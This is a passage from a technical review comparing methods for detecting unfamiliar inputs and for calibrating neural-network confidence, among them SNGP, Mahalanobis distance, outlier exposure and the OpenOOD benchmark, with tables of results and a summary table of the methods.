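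| Ensemble of SNGPs | 96.4% | 0.009 | 0.042 | 0.967 | 0.920 |

A single SNGP was better than the ensemble at detecting house numbers as out-of-distribution, but the ensemble was better at detecting CIFAR-100 photographs, more accurate and slightly better calibrated. The pattern was similar for networks trained on CIFAR-100, where SNGP's AUROC was 0.846 on house numbers, against 0.812 for the ensemble, and 0.798 on CIFAR-10 photographs, against 0.814. The SNGP trained on CIFAR-100 was also much better calibrated than the ensemble on corrupted images, with an ECE of 0.060 against 0.146.

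These results support the Gaussian process layer more than the theory behind SNGP. Spectral normalisation alone changed almost nothing, and adding it to the Gaussian process layer made hardly any difference on CIFAR-10. If feature collapse were the main obstacle on these images and spectral normalisation prevented it, the full method should have done clearly better than the layer alone.

The 2020 paper had found just that, with an ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images of 0.175 for the Gaussian process layer alone and 0.090 for the full method. Liu and colleagues also reported better detection than the ensemble on CIFAR-100 photographs, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.905 against 0.888, but they used a different score, which depends on the size of the logits and not just on the class probabilities. The two papers also average over the uncertain logits in different ways, and the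 later one tunes the strength of the Gaussian process on held-out data. Any of these differences might explain why spectral normalisation mattered less in the later paper.

On ImageNet, SNGP's accuracy was 76.1%, about the same as the ordinary network's 76.2% and below the ensemble's 77.9%. Its ECE was 0.013 on clean images and 0.045 on corrupted ones, slightly lower than the ensemble's 0.017 and 0.047. An ensemble of SNGPs was as accurate as the ordinary ensemble, but its ECE on clean images was 0.039, higher than that of the ordinary ensemble or a single SNGP, so averaging well-calibrated probabilities does not always improve calibration.

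SNGP's main advantage over an ensemble is that it needs less computation. In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, a prediction took 3.9 milliseconds with an ordinary network, 6.3 with SNGP and 38.1 with an ensemble of ten networks.

### Sentences and genes

Both parts of SNGP clearly helped in a language task. The CLINC dataset contains requests to a digital assistant that offers 150 services, along with 1,500 requests that match none of them. Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer for text, only on requests the assistant can handle. The ECE in the table covers both kinds of request.

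| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, unmatched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 95.4% | 0.037 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 0.941 |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 |
| Ensemble of SNGPs | 97.4% | 0.009 | 0.973 |

Each part of SNGP improved the ranking on its own but worsened the calibration, while the full method improved both. SNGP matched the ensemble in detection and calibration at about a fifth of the prediction time, but was less accurate.

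In a third, much harder test, Liu and colleagues trained a network to assign DNA sequences to ten classes of bacteria and tested it on sixty classes that biologists had discovered later. The AUROC for detecting the new classes was 0.640 for the ordinary network, 0.672 for SNGP and 0.671 for an ensemble. All three are far from reliable detection, and in practice 60% to 80% of sequences may come from unknown classes.

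### Gaussians that only score

Another use of Gaussians in the features is to fit them to the training examples and measure how far a new input lies from them. Lee and colleagues did this in 2018 with the Mahalanobis distance. For each class $k$, let $\mu_k$ be the average feature vector, and let $C$ be a covariance matrix shared by all the classes. The distance from an input with features $h$ to the nearest class is

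$$M(h) = \min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^\top C^{-1}(h-\mu_k)$$

A large value marks the input as unfamiliar. The covariance plays the same role as in CCU's distance between images.

This score leaves the class posterior unchanged. If there is one feature with a standard deviation of 1, and the class averages are 0 and 10, an input with a feature of 20 lies ten standard deviations from the nearer class, so the score flags it. But the class probabilities calculated from the same two Gaussians have log-odds of $(20^2-10^2)/2=150$, which is practical certainty. These log-odds depend on the ratio of the densities, which doesn't reflect that both are tiny, and the same is true of the ideal classifier for Gaussian noise.

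DDU, a 2021 method by Mukhoti and colleagues, applies the same idea to a network with spectral normalisation. It fits a separate Gaussian to the features of each class and uses their combined density as the score. The softmax still gives the probabilities of the known classes, while the density indicates whether the input resembles the training data. Getting a class posterior that fades to uniform would require converting the density into the mixture weight $w(x)$ from the opening section.

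Liu and colleagues say that such methods need too many computing resources for tasks with very many classes. With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the covariance matrices alone would have more than four billion entries. Sharing a single matrix across classes, as in the Mahalanobis distance, avoids this problem.

Even for SNGP, a score based on the size of the logits can detect unfamiliar inputs better than the confidence does. When the CIFAR-10 network was tested on images of house numbers, this score had an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.960 for the confidence.

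### Which distance should the network preserve?

The obvious objection to SNGP is that its guarantee concerns distance between raw inputs such as pixels, which often has little to do with content. The Gaussians on pixels in the previous section had the same problem. It also arises in text, where adding the single word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning. A network that preserved raw distance would be a poor classifier, because a good one has to ignore shifts and changes of lighting.

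In 2020 Liu and colleagues argued that the two-sided limit usually leads a network to preserve meaningful distances, but in 2022 they wrote that strict preservation is impossible in practice and probably undesirable. The proof assumes that inputs and features have the same number of dimensions, but most networks compress their inputs and so lose information. A very tight limit also pushes each block towards returning its input unchanged, so the network can't learn much. They observed a related problem with the gradient penalty used in DUQ, an earlier method. When they combined this penalty with their own output layer, training became unstable and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell slightly.

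They respond by tuning the limit and preserving distance only approximately. They also cite a 2021 analysis by Smith and colleagues, which concluded that, under mild assumptions, residual networks approximately preserve distances between the coarse, slowly varying parts of images. That would make the guarantee more relevant to large shapes than to fine texture.

Data augmentation can also teach a network which differences matter. AugMix, for example, trains on images altered in ways that leave their content intact, so the network learns to ignore those alterations. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, adding AugMix raised the AUROC from 0.964 to 0.978 for the Gaussian process layer alone and from 0.960 to 0.976 for full SNGP. Augmentation helped much more than spectral normalisation on this test, although for CIFAR-100 full SNGP kept a small lead over the layer alone, 0.870 against 0.855.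 Augmentation requires knowing which alterations are harmless, which is much less clear for data such as DNA sequences than for photographs.

Distance from the training data is also the wrong measure for some kinds of uncertainty. A blurred digit halfway between a 3 and an 8 may be close to many training images even though the right confidence is near 0.5. Liu and colleagues recommend using distance from the class boundary when all inputs come from the task and the aim is to find ambiguous ones. SNGP's averaging formula uses both distances, because the logit's mean reflects distance from the boundary and its variance reflects distance from the data.

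## Comparisons of the methods on the same tests

Most of the results so far come from the papers that introduced the methods, and each paper chose its own datasets, architectures and attacks. Comparisons under a single protocol remove much of that freedom, but each covers only some of the methods.

### Six classifiers in a plane

Grefsrud and colleagues tested their six methods on points in a plane, where they could calculate the true class probabilities. Each point has a random direction and a distance from the origin that depends on its class. The average distances for the two classes are 10 and 18 in one problem, and 6 and 12 in the other. The classes overlap so much that even a perfect classifier would be right only about 74% of the time. They trained the methods on 250 to 10,000 points, then tested them at distances of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000, where there are almost no training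 data.

The four neural methods use small ReLU networks:

- an ensemble of 20 networks
- an ensemble with "conflictual loss", which biases half of the networks towards each class so that they disagree where data are scarce
- Monte Carlo dropout, which averages 200 predictions from one network and randomly switches off some of its weights each time
- evidential deep learning, which turns evidence for each class into probabilities with the same formula as EV-AT

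One of the other two methods is a Gaussian process whose correlations fade with distance, as in SNGP. The other is a Dirichlet process mixture, which models inputs and labels together as a weighted sum of Gaussian components, each with its own class probabilities.

Far from the data, both ensembles and dropout gave one class a probability of almost 1, and the individual predictions within each method rarely disagreed. Evidential learning also gave one class a probability of almost 1 on the second problem, but gave noisy probabilities around 0.9 on the first. The Gaussian process stayed near 0.5 whatever the size of the training set.

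Near certainty happens to be correct on these two problems because the density of the inner class falls faster with distance. At a distance of 100, the true probability of the outer class is within a billionth of 1. In the thin outer part of the second dataset, the networks' probabilities matched the true ones almost perfectly, while those from the Gaussian process and the mixture were underconfident.

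Results on a third problem suggest that the networks had done well by chance. Grefsrud and colleagues gave both classes the same distribution, so the true probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the probabilities from the ensembles and dropout varied widely with direction and with the training settings, while those from the Gaussian process and the mixture stayed close to 0.5.

On the first two problems, however, the mixture's prediction far from the data was close to 0.5 with 250 training points but drifted towards 1 with more. This is surprising because each component starts from a uniform prior over the class probabilities, so the prediction should be 0.5 where there are no data.

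Grefsrud and colleagues could not establish the cause of the drift. They suspect either a flaw in the mathematical framework or numerical errors, because the mixture has to divide one extremely small density by another. They found no sign that the simulation had failed to converge, and changing the strength of the prior did not remove the drift. They also suggest that the class more common in the outer part of the data gains probability there, and that the other components should balance this gain but do not.

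This last suggestion fits the earlier analysis of Gaussian bumps, in which the widest bump determines the prediction far from the data. Suppose the widest component contains only points of the outer class. With the estimate from the opening section and $\alpha=1$, its probability for that class is 0.80 with three points and 0.99 with a hundred. More data would then push the prediction far from the data towards 1, even without numerical error. The dominance of the widest component would also explain the 0.5 on the third problem, where that component would contain both classes equally. The study does not test this explanation.

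Changing other training settings did not fix the networks' overconfidence. Some settings produced moderate probabilities far from the data, but those networks also classified the task's own data poorly. Replacing ReLU with tanh, which bounds the logits, made the probabilities level off at around 0.8. Disagreement within the tanh ensembles grew with distance from the data on the second problem but not the first.

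The researchers warn against generalising beyond their three small datasets. They did not test training on outliers, CCU or SNGP.

### Does uncertainty rise in the right direction?

Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026), in *Draining Fictitious Knots*, measure directly whether uncertainty rises away from the data. For each test point $x_t$, they find the nearest of a set of reference points, $\tau_t$, and check whether the uncertainty $u$ rises, or at least does not fall, when $x_t$ moves directly away from it. Sampled distance-awareness (SDA) is the share of test points that pass:

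$$\text{SDA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\nabla u(x_t)\cdot(x_t-\tau_t)\ge 0\bigr]$$

If uncertainty had nothing to do with distance, the score would be about 50%.

Their models predict numbers instead of classes. One task is to learn a smooth function of two inputs, and the other is to locate a face in a photograph summarised by 100 numbers. The researchers study spline networks, which replace ordinary weights with learned curves made of polynomial pieces. The pieces join at knots, which they take from the training inputs and use as the reference points for SDA. DAREK, an earlier method by the same researchers, calculates an error bound for such a network from the distance to the knots. The table gives results for the one-layer versions.

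| Method | SDA, 2 inputs | SDA, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five spline networks | 44.9% | 52.1% |
| DAREK | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| DAREK with correction | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Gaussian process | 100.0% | 99.6% |

DAREK makes mistakes because it treats each coordinate separately. If the knots are (−1, 0) and (1, 2), their values are −1 and 1 on the first axis and 0 and 2 on the second, so DAREK also reports low uncertainty at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), where there may be no data. Five knots in two dimensions produce a grid of 25 such points, 20 of which are not knots. The correction computes a second uncertainty, proportional to the distance from the nearest real knot, and uses the larger of the two. The high score after correction therefore results mostly from the design.

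The ensemble's score is weak evidence of how ensembles behave outside their training data. In the two-input task, the 1,000 training points fill the same square as the test points, so a test point typically has a training point about 0.06 away. SDA measures distance to only five of the training points, and there is no reason to expect an ensemble trained on all 1,000 to become more uncertain as an input moves away from those five. SDA also counts a tiny increase in uncertainty as much as a large one.

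Even so, the measure could be useful for classifiers because it would directly test the claim behind SNGP and similar methods. AUROC tests only whether two chosen sets of images receive different scores.

### Distance does not help find ordinary mistakes

A distance that indicates unfamiliarity might also reveal which images within its task a classifier gets wrong. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tests this with a ResNet-18 that misclassified 708 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It compares confidence, entropy (which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly), and the distance from an image's features to the average features of its predicted class. It also combines these scores using logistic regression.

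In the table, AUROC measures how well wrong predictions are separated from correct ones. The last column is the share of test images accepted at a threshold chosen with 1,000 labelled images. This threshold guarantees, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of accepted predictions are wrong.

| Score | AUROC for errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted | Accepted with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
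| Confidence | 0.923 | 8 | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 84.8% |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 84.8% |
| Feature distance | 0.822 | 48 | 62.0% |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | 80.6% |

Adding the distance made the combined score worse. With only 250 labelled images, no threshold on the distance or on a score that included it met the 5% guarantee, while thresholds on the other three scores still accepted about 71% of images.

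Gogulapati offers some untested explanations. Most of the information in distance may already be in the confidence, and the rest may be noise. Logistic regression is also trained to fit error probabilities rather than to rank predictions. Confidences of 0.999 and 0.9999 differ by only about 0.01 standard deviations on this data, so an ordinary difference in distance can reverse their order in the combined score. This fits the finding that the combined score did worst among the most trusted predictions.

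The result agrees with Liu and colleagues' advice to use distance from the class boundary when all inputs belong to the task. Gogulapati's version ignores correlations between features, though, and according to the study, the Mahalanobis distance or the distance to the nearest training examples might do better. The study also used a single training run and no corrupted or unfamiliar images, so it didn't test the inputs for which researchers usually propose such distances.

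### Near and far images in a broad benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5 offers a much wider comparison on unfamiliar images, though its results date from 2023. Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods with the same architectures and averaged the results over three training runs, except on ImageNet. They tuned the settings on separate validation images, whereas some earlier papers had tuned them on the test images. They also made sure that the training outliers shared no classes with the test outliers. These classes had overlapped in the first version of the benchmark, so a network could learn to recognise the test outliers during training.

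The next table gives the AUROC for near and far inputs, in that order. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.809 / 0.798 | 0.825 / 0.909 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.587 / 0.694 | 0.619 / 0.747 | 0.554 / 0.743 |
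| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.802 / 0.829 | 0.826 / 0.881 | 0.770 / 0.864 |
| VOS (artificial outliers) | 0.877 / 0.908 | 0.809 / 0.813 | 0.825 / 0.910 | |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 / 0.960 | 0.883 / 0.814 | 0.848 / 0.890 | |

Plain confidence is difficult to outperform. As the number of classes grows, the Mahalanobis distance drops to nearly chance performance on unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data. The relative version recovers most of the loss by subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the classes together, which cancels variation that the classes share. A Gaussian model of features can therefore rank unfamiliar images about as well as confidence does, but its performance depends heavily on the details of the model.

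Outlier exposure has the highest AUROC in the table on near inputs wherever the researchers tried it. For CIFAR-100, its gain over confidence was 8.0 points on near inputs and 3.7 on far ones. The larger gain on near inputs makes sense given that the outliers were ImageNet photographs of objects, and so were half of the near datasets, while the far datasets contained digits, textures and scenes. On ImageNet-200, the gain shrank to 1.5 points on near inputs, and on far inputs outlier exposure was slightly worse than confidence. Zhang and colleagues left it out of the full ImageNet comparison because they found it difficult to collect outliers that didn't overlap with the test images.

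No method scored highest on every test. ASH, which sets most of a late layer's activations to zero before computing a score, had the highest far AUROC on ImageNet, 0.957, but only 0.785 on CIFAR-10. Training with AugMix, which alters the training images, raised ASH's near AUROC on ImageNet from 0.782 to 0.822, although AugMix was not designed for detection.

For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets into near and far by content, but for ImageNet they grouped them by how well detectors performed. The difference between near and far in the ImageNet results is therefore partly a result of the grouping. The comparison leaves out SNGP and the Laplace approximation, and its main results include no adversarially trained networks. Its main measure is AUROC, which doesn't measure how confident the methods are on strange images.

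### Is unfamiliarity the same as doubt?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that a classifier's confidence measures how certain it is about which known class applies, and a feature distance measures how unusual the features are. Neither is the probability that an image comes from a different distribution than the training data.

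A good classifier should have low confidence in any single label for an ImageNet photograph that shows several objects, even though the photograph is familiar. Li and colleagues tested how well scores based on the logits separated such photographs from images of unfamiliar classes, and the AUROC was only about 0.6. Accepting unfamiliar images is also a common error. Across 14 ImageNet models, a threshold that accepted 95% of task images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

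False alarms on ambiguous images matter less to someone who needs class probabilities than to someone who needs to detect images from outside the task. If a photograph shows a desk and a chair, splitting the probability evenly between the two classes is a good prediction, though it would count as a false alarm in detection. A confident prediction on an image from outside the task is harmful for both uses.

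One of the paper's language examples has a similar problem. A model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another was as confident on SNLI, a dataset it had not trained on, as on its own data. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, but SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model's confidence there can be justified.

The problem with features is harder to avoid. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, another case of feature collapse. To estimate how much information the features of larger networks contain, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both task images and unfamiliar images, an advantage that a practical detector never has. They call the classifier's remaining error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

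A detector may fail to use information that is present in the features. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful feature directions raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, and choosing them requires examples of the unfamiliar data that the classifier will encounter.

### What the critique means for each kind of method

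Outlier exposure also improved detection on most datasets in Li and colleagues' experiments, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes. When Zhang and colleagues used the same outliers for CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell only from 95.1% to 94.6%. A test on clean images can therefore miss most of the loss in accuracy. A network that has learned to assign low confidence to whatever looks different may also do so for a familiar object in an unusual style. Zhang and colleagues found that all current methods had difficulty in their "full-spectrum" tests, which count altered images of familiar classes as in-distribution.

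How well an extra class for unfamiliar inputs works also depends on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but not hamsters or mice, which resemble the known classes more.

They argue that when the uncertainty in the weights is Gaussian, more training data makes detection worse because the weight distribution narrows. When they fitted a last-layer Gaussian to three ImageNet classes, its detection performance approached that of the ordinary network as the training set grew. In the earlier one-feature example, increasing the training set from 100 to 10,000 examples similarly reduces the variance of the weight from 0.1 to about 0.001.

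The argument applies less to some Bayesian methods than to others. More data don't reduce a last-layer Gaussian's variance in feature directions that are absent from the data, and in Grefsrud and colleagues' study, more data didn't move the Gaussian process's predicted probabilities away from 0.5.

A density model of the task data doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the task data follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and the outliers one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true task density gives −2 and 2 the same score, though outliers are much more common at 2. Its AUROC is 0.86, while a badly wrong density centred far to the left reaches 0.92. With Gaussians fitted to ImageNet features, detection also improved steadily as the researchers made the fit worse.

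Detection depends on the ratio of two densities, and CCU calculates that ratio. CCU therefore avoids the objection in principle, but even with perfect knowledge of the task data, it does so only if its outlier density resembles that of the outliers it is later given.

Large pretrained models reduce these problems but don't remove them. Li and colleagues compared twelve models on ImageNet and a set of closely related unfamiliar classes. The largest was a version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on images from across the internet. With its features, even the linear classifier trained on the unfamiliar images had an AUROC below 95%, and the best of six practical scores did worse. Larger models and more varied pretraining generally helped, but progress on near inputs was very slow. Some of that progress may have come from the presence of the "unfamiliar" classes in the pretraining data,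 as with KDN's transformer.

### The methods side by side

The final table combines these comparisons with results from the methods' own papers, such as those on CCAT, ACET, CCU and SNGP. The entries come from different datasets, so the table is not a ranking. An empty cell means none of the results above covers that case.

| Method | Near the data | Unfamiliar natural inputs | Far limit | Worst-case search | Cost |
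|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | Accurate, often overconfident | Often confident, though ranking can be good | Certain in almost every direction | Confident errors are easy to find | One network |
| Averaging over Gaussian noise | Softer class boundaries | | Certain wherever the base network is | Label guaranteed within a small radius | Many noisy copies per prediction |
| CCAT | Rejects many slightly altered images | | Certain | Good on MNIST, poor on CIFAR-10 | Search during training |
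| Labels matched to noise or blur | More accurate on corrupted images | | Certain for ReLU networks | | |
| Adversarial training | Less confident, calibration better or worse | Slightly less confident, ranking no better | Certain | Resists the trained attack better than others | Search during training |
| ACET with noise | Accuracy kept | Helps on house numbers, hardly on similar photographs | Certain, usually farther out | Few confident errors near noise | Search during training |
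| Outlier exposure | Accuracy can fall on altered images | Good if the training outliers are similar | Certain | Fails | Outlier collection |
| ProoD | Accuracy kept | Good on house numbers | Uniform | Guaranteed, but weakly | Outlier collection and a second, small network |
| CCU | Accuracy equal or slightly lower | Similar to outlier exposure | Uniform | Guaranteed in balls around noise | Outlier collection and Gaussian mixtures |
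| KDN | Accuracy slightly lower | Low confidence with pretrained features | Class frequencies | | Comparison of all training pairs |
| Mahalanobis distance | | Ranking from near chance to good | Class probabilities unchanged | | Covariance of the features |
| Last-layer Gaussian | Less confident | Less confident, ranking similar | Below 1, sometimes only just | | Seconds to fit |
| SNGP | Usually better calibrated | Better on house numbers than on related classes | Uniform when the features are far away | | About 1.6 times the prediction time |
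| Ensemble | Accurate and well calibrated | Good on related classes | A fixed level, possibly 1 | Fails | One network per member |
| Gaussian process on the inputs | Well calibrated on synthetic data | | Uniform | | Grows with the cube of the training set |
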